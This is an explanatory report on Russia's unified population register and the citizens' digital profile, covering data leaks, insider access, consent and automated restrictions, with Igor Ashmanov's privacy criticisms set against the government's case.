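# Igor Ashmanov's opposition to Russia's population register and digital profiles

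## How the register and the digital profile work, and who Ashmanov is

On 8 June 2020 President Vladimir Putin signed Federal Law 168-FZ, which set up a single compulsory register to store data on the entire population of Russia. Its full name is the unified federal information register, which Russian news reports shorten to ЕФИР or, more recently, ЕРН. By then the government was already testing a second system, the digital profile, which takes data that government agencies hold on a citizen and, with the citizen's consent, passes it to banks and other organisations.

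Both systems drew criticism, some of it from people who feared leaks. Igor Ashmanov, an IT entrepreneur, has warned that such systems endanger privacy and lead towards rating people. He is active in the Presidential Council for Civil Society and Human Rights (the Human Rights Council), which advises the president.

### Igor Ashmanov

Ashmanov was born in Moscow in 1962 into a family of mathematicians, studied algebra at Moscow State University and became known for language software. He led the development of ORFO, a Russian spell checker that Microsoft chose in 1994 for the Russian edition of Office. In 1999 he moved to Rambler, a Russian web portal with its own search engine, where he directed software research and then, for a few months in 2001, all operations. Later that year he founded Ashmanov & Partners, a consulting firm that pioneered search engine optimisation in Russia. Nanosemantics,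 an artificial intelligence business, grew out of the firm from 2005. Another of his companies, Kribrum, monitors social media.

Ashmanov has sat on a working group on the digital economy in the presidential administration, a digital economy council at the State Duma (the lower house of parliament) and an information security group at the communications ministry. He also lectures at two military academies on big data, social networks and information warfare. His criticism therefore comes from within the establishment. Because his businesses analyse data, he knows first-hand what such analysis can yield, but he also has an interest in who may process data about Russians.

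### What the register holds

The law requires every Russian citizen to be in the register, and it also covers some categories of foreigners and stateless people. Kildeev (2021), in *Legal Frameworks for Creating Databases on the Population in Russia and Abroad*, found that the law makes no exceptions for citizens and gives them no way to block access to their entries or restrict who receives the data.

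Much of each register entry is ordinary civil data. *Росстату могут дать право обезличивать данные из единого регистра населения* (2026), from the parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta, lists name, date and place of birth and death, sex, marital status, family ties, civil registry records, business activity, military registration, education and qualifications. *Russia introduces a unified federal register of population data*, from BIIA, a trade association of business information firms, also lists citizenship.

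The entry also contains identifiers, numbers that let an official match records about one person across databases. The most familiar are the taxpayer number (INN) and the pension insurance number (SNILS). According to Kildeev, the register brings together practically every identifier in the state's databases, including the one from Gosuslugi, the portal where Russians request state services. Each entry also gets its own number, which is never reused or duplicated anywhere in the country. Opponents of the law took this number as proof that the state meant to number its citizens and take away their names.

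Parlamentskaya Gazeta's list does not include income, bank accounts, real estate or medical records. The omission of income means less than it seems to, because the Federal Tax Service operates the register. Natalia Kornienko, a tax specialist at the Gaidar Institute, an economic research institute in Moscow, said in a radio interview while parliament was considering the bill that the tax service already had information on all sources of household income. It could work out a household's total fairly easily, she said, but had difficulty doing so legally, and the register would solve that. She also expected the tax service to gain no extra supervisory powers, which is only just compatible with its gaining a lawful way to add up a family's income.

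Twelve government bodies supply the data. Kornienko explained that before the law, agencies exchanged personal data under agreements between departments, and the tax service already received family data from the civil registry offices. The law gave these exchanges a statutory basis and allowed the tax service to pass data to other departments on official request. Once the service has grouped records using an identifier, it can retrieve a whole family. The bill left the details of kinship to a later government decree, so Kornienko could only assume that a family would mean spouses, parents and children. She did not rule out that the state might later ask for more distant relatives.

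State and municipal bodies may use the register when they provide services. According to Parlamentskaya Gazeta, ordinary citizens have no direct access to it. Yet in June 2026, RT's *Россиянам посоветовали ежегодно проверять данные в Едином регистре населения* (2026) reported that Vladimir Vinogradov, an expert, had urged Russians to check their data in the register at least once a year, because an error can get in the way of a loan, a state service or a transaction. The two statements are consistent only if citizens see their entries through an intermediary, such as an agency or a portal.

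The law took effect in stages, and sources differ on when the first began. Human Rights Watch (2020), which judged that the law infringes the right to privacy, gave the date as 1 January 2022. *Unified Federal Register of Population Data*, by the business information company Credinform, puts the law in force from the day it was signed, with certain provisions following on 1 January 2024 and 1 January 2025. Perhaps the law was formally in force from 2020 but began to have practical effect in 2022. Until 1 January 2023, no legislation could name the register as the single, obligatory source of data on a person, and the transition period ran to 31 December 2025.

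Suppose Anna Petrova marries and becomes Anna Sokolova. The registry office records the marriage, and the tax service, which receives the office's data, updates her entry in the register with her new surname, her marital status and a link to her husband. Her INN, SNILS and entry number stay the same, so the new surname should not create a duplicate entry. If she has a child, the birth record reaches the register the same way. An official handling her benefit application can look up the marriage and the child without asking her for certificates. But if the clerk at the registry office mistypes "Sokolova", the benefits official will see the misspelling too.

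### How the digital profile works

The digital profile is formally still an experiment. The government ordered it in Decree 710, *О проведении эксперимента по повышению качества и связанности данных* (2019), to run from 1 July 2019 to 31 March 2020. It has since been extended to 31 December 2030, according to RIA Novosti's *В цифровой профиль россиян включили данные об автомобиле и образовании* (2026).

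A bill that would have defined the profile in statute failed in January 2022. Ostroushko (2022), in *Problems of legal support of the process of introducing a digital profile*, observed that banks were by then using a system that the law did not define, although official documents offered several definitions. The narrower ones describe a set of information, or of "digital records", in the systems of state bodies and certain organisations. A government subcommittee's definition is much broader and goes well beyond the working service. It describes a complex system based on the analysis of data in all information systems and telecommunication networks.

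Suppose Anna Sokolova now wants a loan. According to Raiffeisenbank's description of the service, she needs a verified Gosuslugi account, which she uses to log in to the bank. The bank requests her data and, if she consents, the system sends it from the state's databases without any paperwork. For instance, an automatic statement from the Pension Fund can confirm her income and improve her chances of approval.

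Afterwards she can open her Gosuslugi account, see which organisations have received access and withdraw any consent she has given. She could also have refused at the start. Antipov (2026) reports in *Зачем цифровому профилю знать политические взгляды россиян?* that, according to the Bank of Russia, the central bank, use of the profile is optional and a customer may provide the documents in another way that the organisation accepts.

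Kalinina reported in *Банки сократят с 50 лет до 7 дней срок хранения данных* (2026) that banks would keep borrowers' data from the digital profile for seven days instead of 50 years. Consents for loans, overdrafts and credit reports would also last one week.

The service has grown since its launch in May 2020. By 1 October 2026 citizens had given nearly 190 million consents for financial services, according to the Bank of Russia figures that Antipov cites. This is not a count of people, since a borrower who applies to five banks may give five consents. By October 2026 the profile offered 41 kinds of data on individuals, including passport details, income, real estate and vehicles, up from 27 in September 2021 (ICT.Moscow, *CBR to Discuss with Banks the Creation of a Platform*, 2021). It also supported 53 services. The Bank of Russia's *Digital Profile capabilities expanded* (2024) put the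 number of services for individuals at 47 in May 2024.

The range of organisations that can receive the data has also widened. Banks and insurers came first, and some microfinance lenders joined a year later, according to the Bank of Russia's *Microfinance organisations to interact with individuals via Public Services Portal* (2021). In September 2026 the government gave access to credit cooperatives, agricultural credit cooperatives, pawnshops and trade organisers. RIA Novosti reported that from 3 October the available data also included bankruptcy, registered intellectual property, extracts from the vehicle register, and education (including university enrolment and the student card).

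The digital profile, which helped borrowers prove their income, is due to carry more kinds of data. Mamonova (2026), in *В России планируется расширить цифровой профиль гражданина*, relayed an account by Artem Sheikin, a senator who helps lead the upper house's council on the digital economy. He said the additions would include whether a person has a criminal record, electronic sick notes, and the right to maternity capital (a state grant to families with children) along with the unspent balance. The agencies will add these items gradually, some of them only in 2027.

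At least at first, the profile did not draw on the register. Ostroushko was puzzled that the experiment's list of sources left out the one database that already brought together much of what the profile needed. He attributed this to poor coordination between the tax service, which is responsible for the register, and the digital development ministry, which coordinates the profile.

### The government's case for one register

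Russian officials had wanted a population register long before 2020. *On the Establishment of the Population Register and the Use of Administrative Data* (Chudinovskikh, 2021) traces the idea to a 1938 memorandum in which a consultant at the Soviet planning agency proposed keeping a card for every person, arranged by family. Work on a state register in the 1970s did not get past sketches because there wasn't enough money.

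According to a draft concept published by the communications ministry in 2003, the lack of reliable shared data led the state to pay pensions to people who had died or moved away and unemployment benefits to people with no claim to them. The state also had trouble collecting income tax because it lacked a full list of taxpayers. According to a second concept, approved by the government in 2005, each agency was also entering the same information about the same people, so the budget paid for this work several times over, and nobody could compare the results. The plan was to finish within seven years, but the agencies treated the concept as optional, and almost fifteen years went by before the law was passed.

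The arguments of 2020 were much the same. Kildeev writes that the law's backers spoke of easier exchange of information between agencies, and the explanatory note to the bill named better tax collection as an aim, though the law itself does not mention it. The law gives its main purpose as creating a single system for recording data on the population, which Kildeev describes as collection for the sake of collection. He objects that Russia's law on personal data requires whoever processes such data to have a specific purpose, fixed in advance. The old concepts did offer specific purposes, and it is odd that the law left them out.

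The underlying problem is real. Chudinovskikh compared the Interior Ministry's residence registration records with population estimates from Rosstat, the state statistics service. In Moscow the registered population was almost three million lower than Rosstat's estimate, while in many other regions it was much higher. For 2015–2019, Rosstat counted nearly 20% more deaths than the number of people the authorities had removed from the residence records as dead. With such a gap, pension payments could continue after someone's death.

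A working register would give statisticians faster, more consistent figures on births, deaths and migration, and Chudinovskikh expected a revolution in the field if the state carried out everything it had planned. She was less confident about the data that would go into it. A register removes duplicates, but this does not by itself show which of two conflicting records is correct. The Interior Ministry's records were an obvious foundation for the register, but her comparison had just shown how much they could differ from other counts, so she wanted their quality assessed first.

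Russia is not unusual in seeking a unified population register. *Overview of European legislation in the field of creating and functioning of population registers* lists Austria, Belgium, Denmark, France, Hungary, Iceland, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Finland as countries that run one, although their systems differ and no common legal model exists.

### The bill of November 2026

Agencies could choose whether to use the register in its first years. Bill 38787-9, which the government submitted to the State Duma in November 2026, would require state and municipal bodies, from 1 March 2027, to take their population data from the register when they provide services and carry out related functions.

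Lawyers read the change somewhat differently. Albina Molodchikova told the trade publication ComNews, in *ЕРН станет единым источником информации о гражданах* (2026), that the bill was technical in form but would complete the register's change from an auxiliary database into the only reference source on each person. On her reading, agencies would keep their own databases but could no longer exchange data from them, and all exchanges would go through the register. Alexander Zoloev, another lawyer, used the milder-sounding term "priority" source. The difference could matter for Anna Sokolova. If the register is only the first place to look, her marriage certificate may settle a dispute over a misspelt surname at the counter, but if it is the only place, she may have to get the entry corrected before anything else can happen.

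The bill would also let Rosstat, the state statistics service, receive records from the register with names attached and anonymise them itself. At present, Molodchikova said, it gets the data only in anonymised form. The explanatory note presents the change as a safeguard that would exclude the risk of unjustified and excessive processing of personal data. If Molodchikova is right about the present rule, this reasoning is hard to follow, because the bill would give named records to an agency that now works without them.

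The 2030 census is a more practical motive. The finance ministry wants to fill it in partly from administrative data, which Molodchikova says would be a first. Names would let statisticians match a register entry with a census form. They also have reason to want fuller records. Chudinovskikh notes that the administrative data in the 2010 census contained so few details that citizenship was missing for 4.1 million people and region of birth for 4.5 million.

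A third group of changes would have the Interior Ministry report only outcomes, not intermediate steps. For example, the register would show that a person has lost a foreign citizenship, whereas it now shows that the person has applied to give it up. Some of the bill's provisions would take effect 180 days after publication, to give agencies time to switch their services to the register's data.

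## Joined data, insider access and leaks

Ashmanov is not known to have mentioned the population register or Law 168-FZ by name, though he may have done so in the Human Rights Council. His known remarks are about the digitalisation of the state in general and the personal data leaks that have come with it.

In September 2020, three months after Putin signed the law, Ashmanov spoke at a Council round table on human rights and digital technology. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russia* (2020), the Council's head, Valery Fadeyev, listed surveillance, the protection of personal data and cyber fraud among the dangers. In October, at a Council conference on human rights during the pandemic, Ashmanov said that government bodies were "enthusiastically digitalising everything and everyone". He thought the government had many "evangelists" of total digitalisation and warned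 that, if nobody controlled them, they could violate people's rights to privacy, to protection of their online identity and to stay out of the digital sphere. The BEARR Trust's *Russia* (2020) carries these remarks in English.

By July 2026 his complaint was more concrete. Nakanune, a Russian news site, summarized an interview with him as saying that personal data are leaking en masse and nobody bears responsibility. In the headline, he accuses the authorities of trying to solve social problems by technical means. The Russian verb for "leaking" in the summary, *slivat'*, often describes someone passing information on deliberately, so it fits a bribed clerk as well as a hacker.

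None of this is a developed argument against joining databases, and no remark by Ashmanov about officials or administrators gaining power through access to data has been found. Others criticised the law directly. Human Rights Watch wrote in May 2020, before Putin signed the law, that it weakened personal data protection for everyone living in Russia.

### Why joining records raises the stakes

Names are unreliable for matching records. Suppose one leaked table gives an address for Anna Petrova and another gives a phone number for Anna Sokolova, her married name. A thief with only these tables cannot easily tell that they concern the same woman. If both tables include her INN, a simple program can match them in seconds. *Government databases*, a post on the blog ateo.digital, describes the SNILS and INN as the pair that lets the state "stitch" together data from the tax service, several ministries,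 educational institutions, banks and telephone operators. The blog is a weak source for how much of this data the state has joined, but matching tables by a shared number is a routine database operation.

The register makes it possible to match two tables that have no identifier in common. If one table lists people by SNILS and the other by INN, anyone with a copy of the register can match them, because a register entry contains both numbers. A copy would therefore be useful to a thief even if it held little else.

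Joined records are also worth more than separate ones. In August 2020 anonymous sellers offered a database of passport numbers that they said belonged to people who had registered to vote online on Russia's constitutional amendments. CoinDesk (2020) reported that the sellers admitted the numbers had little value alone. Combined with other leaked databases, however, they could help fraudsters pose as a bank or an official. Moscow's information technology department, which was responsible for the voting system, said the database had nothing to do with the list of online voters and that nothing had leaked from its servers since the start of 2020. The sellers' remark about the numbers' value supports the critics regardless of where the data came from.

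A joined database also has more users. A clinic's records interest mainly the clinic, but any state or municipal body may have a reason to consult a register of the whole population, and the bill of November 2026 would require such bodies to do so.

Finally, nobody can take back a leak. Yana Lantratova, Russia's human rights ombudsman, said in September 2026 that a person can change a password and the bank can reissue a card, but people often cannot change their biometrics, medical history, home address or passport data. Vesti reported that she also cited the 135 database leaks the communications regulator had recorded in 2024. Much of what the register holds is even more permanent, such as Anna Sokolova's date of birth and the names of her parents.

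### An illustration with ten databases

Suppose, using invented figures that do not estimate the security of any real system, that ten separate databases each have an independent 5% chance of a breach in any year. The chance that all ten leak in the same year is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. If a single store with the same 5% chance of a breach held the contents of all ten, everything would leak together once in twenty years on average.

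| Arrangement | Chance of at least one breach in a year | Chance that all ten tables leak in a year | Average number of tables leaked in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate databases | 40% | about 1 in 10 trillion | 0.5 |
| One joined store, with the originals deleted | 5% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Ten databases and a joined store | 43% | 5% | 0.98 |

The average loss is half a table a year in both of the first two rows, so joining the data does not by itself increase it. Joining replaces frequent small losses with a rare total one. If ten tables about a person were worth only ten times as much to a thief as one, the two arrangements would be about equally bad. The objection therefore depends on the joined record being worth more than the separate tables combined.

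In Russia, however, agencies are keeping their own databases alongside the register, so the last row is the closest match. The chance of at least one breach rises only slightly, from 40% to 43%. But the yearly chance that any one table leaks almost doubles, from 5% to 9.75%, because a thief can now get it from two places.

However, illegal sellers already join leaked tables themselves, and their stock grows because leaks are permanent. After ten years, each of the ten separate databases would have a 40% chance of having leaked at least once, so on average four would be available to match. A breach of the register would then add less than the one-year figures suggest, though it would still supply the missing tables and the identifiers for matching the rest correctly.

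Two of the assumptions are doubtful. Breaches are not really independent, since agencies may share contractors, software and poor security practices, which makes a simultaneous leak of several databases more likely than calculated. The register may also be better guarded than an average database. If the yearly chance of a breach were 0.5% instead of 5%, the total loss would occur once in 200 years on average, though such a valuable database would attract more capable thieves.

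### Outside attack and insider access

Unlike an outside attacker, an insider already has a login, so the usual defences, such as encryption and firewalls, do little to stop a clerk who looks up a stranger for money. The clerk also does not need to copy the whole database, and selling one entry a day leaves a trail that looks much like ordinary work.

The number of users matters more here than how well the system is protected against outside attack. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that one user in 10,000 is willing to sell data. A system with 1,000 users will probably have none, while one with 100,000 will have about ten. If the databases are separate, each of the ten can sell only what their own agency holds, but if the databases are joined, each can sell a person's whole entry, unless the system hides the fields that they do not need for their job.

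Russia's black market in personal data became famous in December 2020, after the investigative outlet Bellingcat used phone records and flight manifests from it to identify agents of the FSB, the security service, whom it linked to the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Such records typically reach buyers through employees who look them up for a fee. By joining the flight manifests to the phone records, the journalists could follow named men from place to place. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Moves to Hide Security Officers' Data After Navalny Poisoning Revelations* (2020), lawmakers responded that month with a bill to ban the public dissemination of data about members of the security and law enforcement agencies. The bill would protect the officers but not ordinary people whose phone records were on sale in the same market.

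An outsider can gain an insider's access by hacking someone who has it legitimately. The clearest example comes from Denmark, which has long run the kind of population register that Russia is building. In October 2026 CNews' *Хакер украл данные 8,8 млн граждан страны, введя пароль «123456»* (2026) reported that a hacker had stolen data on 8.8 million people from it. That is more than Denmark's population, presumably because the register keeps entries for people who have died or emigrated. The hacker got in through Pays ApS, a small IT company with authorised access, whose password was "123456". Securing the register itself is of limited use if one of its many authorised users has such a weak password.

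Russia had a similar warning on 5 December 2025, when hackers took control of the website, social media and internal systems of Mikord, a key developer of Russia's digital military register. The register stores data on 25 million people whom the army could call up. Employees noticed the attack only six hours later, when they saw the hackers' post on the company's Instagram account, according to IStories' *What We Learned from a Hacker Attack on the Russian Military Registry* (2025). An attack on a developer does not by itself mean that the 25 million records were stolen. But contractors know how a system works and often have access to it, so the system's security depends partly on theirs.

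Insider access can also be lawful. According to Meduza (2023), Maksut Shadayev, who became digital development minister in 2020, proposed early in his term giving law enforcement and the security services complete access to citizens' personal data. He later denied suggesting it and said others had misunderstood him. If the state had adopted such a plan, more people could have lawfully looked up a citizen's data. Penalties for misuse would have done little to limit this access, because the rules would have allowed it.

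### The government's answer

The sources found for this report include no 2020 statement by an official on how the state would secure the register, so the defence has to be pieced together from the law, later statements and accounts by others.

The register holds only a limited set of fields. Maxima Legal's *Sergei Bakeshin has provided his comments on the creation of a unified* reports an expectation that it would contain no biometrics, medical information, taxes, fines or property. The same list excludes "personally identifiable information", which cannot be right for a register of names, birth dates and tax numbers and may be a translation error. The limit is still a safeguard, because a thief with a full copy would not learn anyone's diagnosis or which flat they own. "Everything" in the ten-database illustration therefore overstates what one breach would reveal. But the limit does not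 prevent identifiers from the register being used to link diagnoses and property records, which are held elsewhere and may already have leaked. Income and real estate data are also already available through the digital profile, although the citizen has to consent to each transfer.

BIIA notes that the Federal Tax Service is responsible for both maintaining the register and securing its data, so in one respect Ashmanov's complaint that nobody is responsible does not apply, because it is clear which agency would have to answer for a leak. Routing all exchanges through the register could also make them easier to protect. Ten agencies that exchange data in pairs may need as many as 45 separate channels, but only ten if each connects to the register instead. Fewer channels are easier to encrypt and monitor, and a central log could record every query. This addresses the fear that data will be intercepted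 in transit, but not the questions of who may make a query and whether anyone reads the log.

The prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, spoke in October 2026 about the security of Gosuslugi, though not of the register. "Their data must be stored reliably," he said of the portal's 120 million users. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that he told the digital development ministry to work out additional conditions for logging in and recovering an account. He also said that cybercrime had fallen by almost a third over eight months, but that criminals were increasingly using artificial intelligence to imitate people's voices and appearance.

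Mishustin's measures would help against a stranger who gets Anna Sokolova's password. This is a serious danger because the stranger could consent to a transfer of her data in her name. But the measures would not stop an official with a valid login from looking her up in the register. His remark about imitation also gives one reason why family ties are sensitive, since a fraudster who has copied a man's voice needs to know who his parents are to deceive them by posing as him.

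The last part of the defence is punishment. In November 2024 Russia added Article 272.1, on the illegal storage and transfer of personal data, to its Criminal Code. According to a Kremlin notice (2024), the article also covers people who transfer such data to foreigners or carry it across the border, and those who create or run websites or software designed for the illegal trade. It exempts data used solely for personal or family needs. The news agency APN reported that fines for leaks would also rise from 30 May 2025.

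These penalties target both the clerk who sells data and the site that resells it, and they are the most direct response to the insider problem. Whether they deter anyone depends on how often the police catch sellers, and sales of single entries are hard to detect. The penalties also do little for victims. In June 2026 Ivan Kurbakov, a lawyer and member of the LDPR, a party in parliament, called for automatic compensation at fixed rates once a leak is established. In remarks carried by Vesti, he said that people whose data have leaked must currently prove the harm themselves. This is difficult because a person who loses money to a fraudster can seldom show which of several leaks gave the fraudster the phone number. On this point, Ashmanov's complaint about responsibility has support within the political establishment.

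### Leaks from 2019 to 2026

State bodies had a poor record of protecting personal data before the register existed. In 2019 Ivan Begtin, co-founder of the non-profit Information Culture, examined government websites and found 23 that revealed pension insurance numbers and 14 that revealed passport details. The sites were misconfigured, so anyone could read the data without hacking or help from corrupt officials. ITPro's *Sensitive data of 2.25 million Russians exposed online* attributes all 2.25 million cases to government sites. The Moscow Times' *Massive Data Breach Exposes Russian Officials' Passports, Reports Say* (2019) attributes only 360,000 people's passport data to them, on at least eight sites, and places another 2.2 million entries on online marketing websites. The smaller figure is therefore safer to use for the state's share. The victims included a deputy chairman of the State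 Duma.

In the largest recent claim, made in January 2025, hackers said on a Telegram channel called Silent Crow that they had stolen another state register, the real estate register. They said it had two billion rows, which is about fourteen for every resident of Russia. Rosreestr, the agency that keeps the register, denied any leak, but according to The New Times' *Hackers Breached the Unified State Real Estate Register in Russia* (2025), the news outlet Agentstvo analysed the sample that the hackers had published and found at least part of it authentic. This doesn't prove that they had all two billion rows, but it suggests that an agency's denial is weak evidence that its data are safe.

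For 2025 and 2026 the totals vary greatly with who is counting:

- The security company Budushcheye found 326 published databases from Russian companies in 2025 and the first half of 2026, with 1.175 billion rows. In APN's report of the count, the security specialist Igor Bederov blamed the depth of Russia's digital services: where there is much data, there are many points at which something can fail.
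- CNews reported 54 new databases with 24.3 million rows for the first half of 2026. In 2025 hackers had published four times as many databases, with 22 times the volume.
- Rostelecom, the national telephone operator, counted more than 370 million leaked records between January and September 2026. Черников (2026), in *В «Ростелекоме» заявили об утечке 370 млн записей о россиянах*, adds that about two thirds of them had appeared before and that someone had repackaged them.

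Without the repackaged records, Rostelecom's count falls to roughly 120 million new records. This is still about five times the CNews figure, and the extra months can hardly explain the whole gap. Even so, the CNews figures have fallen steeply since 2025, and the fall coincides with the higher fines. Better defences may be the cause, as CNews says in its headline, but hackers may also be publishing less and selling more in private. None of the three counts measures sales by insiders, because a clerk who sells one entry at a time never publishes a database. Rostelecom's finding about repackaging supports the ombudsman's warning that old leaks remain in use.

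The share of leaks that comes from the state is also uncertain. APN reported in a headline that the state sector accounted for 73% of leaks of Russians' data in 2025 and that the attacks on it were deliberate, while the Budushcheye count covers companies. If APN's figure is right, the agencies that supply data to the population register are among the main targets.

No leak traced to the population register had come to light by December 2026. This counts only slightly in the government's favour. Agencies do not yet have to use the register, so it may have far fewer users now than it would under the bill of November 2026. Such a leak would also be hard to trace. Names, birth dates and INNs from the register look the same as those from the tax service or a registry office, and a seller who has joined several tables has no reason to reveal where each column came from.

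## Rating people, shutting them out and the right to refuse

Ashmanov has also warned that organisations may use the data they lawfully hold to judge people, even if it never leaks. At the Human Rights Council's conference in October 2020, he described a risk of "digital discrimination", in which tracking people would lead to ways of judging them and, in essence, to "social ratings". A social rating is a score or class given to a person on the basis of collected data, which affects what that person may do or receive. "We could find ourselves in a hellish dystopia," he said, in the BEARR Trust's translation.

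Participants at the same conference discussed a recent example of tracking, the "social monitoring" of Muscovites during the quarantine. Muscovites had complained en masse about it and about unreasonable fines. Fadeyev, the Council's head, admitted that there had been many mistakes but said that the authorities had responded efficiently and dealt with tens of thousands of claims.

A month earlier, at the Council's round table, Ashmanov had objected to an experiment in Perm, where companies had installed cameras and tracking systems throughout schools. The stated purpose was to prevent shootings. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he called this a pretext, argued that schoolchildren need personal space and said that such measures "violate a whole list of human rights". In a July 2026 interview with Nakanune, he complained more generally that the authorities try to solve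 social problems by technical means.

At the round table, he also spoke about people losing their rights without being rated. "Without a smartphone, we literally become stripped of our rights," he said. Fadeyev made a similar point in October, saying that more than three million schoolchildren lived in low-income families that could not afford a computer for each child, so when lessons moved online, education was in essence no longer free.

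### How a record becomes a restriction

In his known remarks, Ashmanov does not explain how tracking people would turn into judging them, but it could happen as follows. An organisation collects data about people, a rule or statistical model sorts them into groups, and a computer imposes a restriction on everyone in one of the groups. Those affected can appeal, but the restriction applies in the meantime. A courier wrongly barred from driving who wins an appeal two months later has still lost two months' wages.

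Much depends on how people are sorted. Under a fixed rule, such as a driving ban for anyone who ignores a draft summons, a man can know in advance what will trigger the penalty. The rule may be harsh, but he can contest a specific fact, for example by showing that he did report to the recruitment office.

A predictive score estimates what someone might do. The person may have broken no rule, which leaves nothing definite to disprove. A score can also flag far more innocent people than offenders. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people in a group of 100,000 will commit an offence, and that a model flags 90% of them but also 5% of everyone else. It will flag 900 future offenders and 4,950 people who would have done nothing, so about 85% of those flagged are innocent. The model would still be right about nearly 95% of the whole group, so an official could truthfully call it accurate.

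In *Цифровой профиль*, a legal analysis of the digital profile, Mochalov (2021) explains why people have so little control over scores. He distinguishes data that people supply, data that devices collect automatically (such as location), and data that an analyst derives from the other two. People can manage much of what they supply, but they have no control over the derived data and may not know it exists. He cites a recommendation in which the Council of Europe warned that profiling can put people into categories without their knowledge and unjustifiably deny them goods or services.

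Mochalov found that the Russian digital profile was not profiling by this standard. It held only official information, which is poorly suited to assessing someone's character or behaviour, although it could already give a preliminary idea of a person's reliability, solvency and business reputation. Some items were sensitive, such as the electronic employment record, which shows the grounds for someone's dismissal.

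An error in a record can also shut people out, even when no rule or score targets them. Vladimir Vinogradov, the expert who urged Russians to check their entries in the population register, said that errors there are not rare. RT reported that he mentioned unrecorded divorces, inaccurate passport details and confusion between people with the same surname. Citizens have no direct access to the database, but he said that since 1 January 2026 they have been able to get an extract through Gosuslugi, a public service centre or the tax service.

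To correct an error, people must go to the agency that supplied the data: the Interior Ministry for a passport, the registry office for marital status, or the tax service for a taxpayer number (INN). If Anna Sokolova divorces and the register still shows her as married, a benefits official may refuse her an allowance for single parents. The official cannot correct the entry, so she would have to go to the registry office, which did not decide her claim.

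The government can fairly reply that joining the data should remove many of the contradictions between separate databases, which, as Mochalov notes, can themselves stop people from doing something the law allows. But the errors that remain will reach more offices. If one entry in 1,000 contained a serious mistake, about 146,000 people in Russia would have one, and under the bill of November 2026 every agency that serves them would rely on it.

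### The defence from consent

Antipov reports that the Bank of Russia answers fears about the digital profile by saying that customers decide for themselves whether to use it. Mochalov is critical of the profile but counts this control among its clear advantages; people who give a bank a paper certificate rarely learn who has read it.

But this defence does not cover the compulsory population register. Under the bill of November 2026, a state agency would consult Anna Sokolova's entry in the register even if she had never used the digital profile. A paper certificate might not protect her from a mistake either, since the official who issues it may be copying the same entry.

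Even for the profile, how freely a person can consent depends on how practical the alternative is. Suppose Anna applies for a loan, and the bank decides in ten minutes with the profile but takes a week with paper documents. If she needs the money before then, her right to refuse is of little use to her. Russian law requires consent to be free, informed and in the person's own interest, but it is hard to say when a slower service becomes pressure to consent.

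Refusing may also count against her. Borrowers with high incomes have good reason to share their data, so a lender may guess that those who refuse earn less, and charge them more. Borrowers with average incomes would then do better to share their data than to be mistaken for poor ones. Once they do, the lender will assume that the remaining refusers earn even less, and in the end almost everyone consents. This argument is theoretical and not a finding about Russian banks, but a voluntary system could in this way produce nearly the same result as a compulsory one.

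Withdrawing consent can stop later transfers, but it does not reverse a decision a lender has already made. The plan to have banks keep borrowers' data for only a week would be a stronger protection in one respect, because borrowers would not have to remember to do anything.

### The conscription register

The clearest Russian case of automatic restrictions on citizens is the law on electronic draft summonses, which Putin signed in April 2023. According to Meduza's *Putin signs law on electronic summonses and restrictions on ‘dodgers’* (2023), it made an electronic summons equivalent to a paper one, created a register of people eligible for military service and closed the borders to "draft dodgers". Until then the authorities had to hand a man his summons in person, so he could avoid the draft fairly easily by not being found.

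Stanovaya (2023), in *Russia's New Conscription Law Brings the Digital Gulag Much, Much Closer*, describes the penalties if a man does not report after a summons appears on Gosuslugi. He may not leave the country, drive, buy or sell real estate, take out a loan or register a small business. Regional governments may add other penalties, such as suspending his social benefits. The penalties apply even if he has no Gosuslugi account or does not use the internet. This is very close to Ashmanov's remark about the smartphone, since a man can lose rights because of a message he had no way to read.

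He can appeal to the draft board or the courts, but Stanovaya expected that all the restrictions would probably apply to him by then. The case therefore includes every step of the mechanism except a score. A fixed rule triggers the restrictions, rather than a prediction about who will be disloyal or avoid service.

The conscription register is separate from the population register and the citizens' digital profile, neither of which imposes these restrictions, though it was to collect data from medical and electoral records, courts and tax returns. The systems overlap in their infrastructure. Government insiders told Meduza that RT Labs, a subsidiary of Rostelecom, would build the conscription register. RT Labs already serviced Gosuslugi and the state's identification system, through which the digital profile also works. A citizen's refusal to share a profile with a bank does not affect the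 conscription register or the restrictions.

Stanovaya sees the law as part of a larger plan, which she dates to 2019, to reward loyalty and punish dissent. For example, people who had "liked" posts by Navalny could later face problems at school or work. That would be much closer to a social rating. However, she cites no document for the plan, and the presidential officials she quotes spoke off the record. She also says that during the pandemic the authorities tried to make access to some services, such as transport, depend on vaccination, but did not write this into law because they feared public discontent. She thought the public was less likely to resist in wartime.

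In July 2026 the State Duma approved a ban on money transfers and consular services for Russians abroad who "evade punishment" under any criminal article or several articles of the administrative code. Journalists called it the law on "civil death", according to Radio Svoboda, the Russian service of the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. This ban also works by a fixed rule. It is triggered by a person's legal status and does not depend on a score or the digital profile.

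### The digital profile of foreign nationals

The digital profile of a foreign national, a separate system with a similar name, comes closer to what Ashmanov feared. Its purpose is to let the state monitor foreigners and restrict what they do, rather than to share data with banks. The Interior Ministry runs it and, according to the human rights group Memorial, the FSB oversees it. It has been in full operation since 30 June 2026.

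Konstantin Troitsky, who wrote Memorial's report on the system, described it in Radio Svoboda's *Тест на мигрантах* (2026). The official list contains 25 groups of data, including photographs, border crossings, routes travelled, medical examinations and students' grades. Government agencies, schools, clinics, banks, hotels, airlines and telephone operators supply the data, as do mobile apps that migrants install.

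Troitsky said algorithms search this data for violations of migration law and automatically add the people they find to a register of controlled persons. People in the register may be unable to transfer money, drive, open a bank account, marry or enrol a child in school. Previously, a police officer had to write a report and a judge had to hold a hearing before the state could expel someone, although the hearing was often a formality. Troitsky said hundreds of thousands of foreigners had already faced expulsion or restrictions without a court decision. They can still appeal, but he expected that a lawyer who asked for the grounds would hear only that this is how the system works, and would not see the technical documents.

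The rating is separate from the fixed rule that a computer applies. In Moscow, where testing began in 2024, the system labels foreigners green, yellow or red, and police officers see the label when they scan a person's electronic card. Troitsky calls this "Sobyanin's traffic light", after the city's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin. According to Sobyanin, green means that the migrant may go, yellow that there are questions, and red that the person is wanted. Memorial's *Digital Profile of a Foreign National* also describes neural networks that rate foreigners' "trustworthiness" before they have committed any offence.

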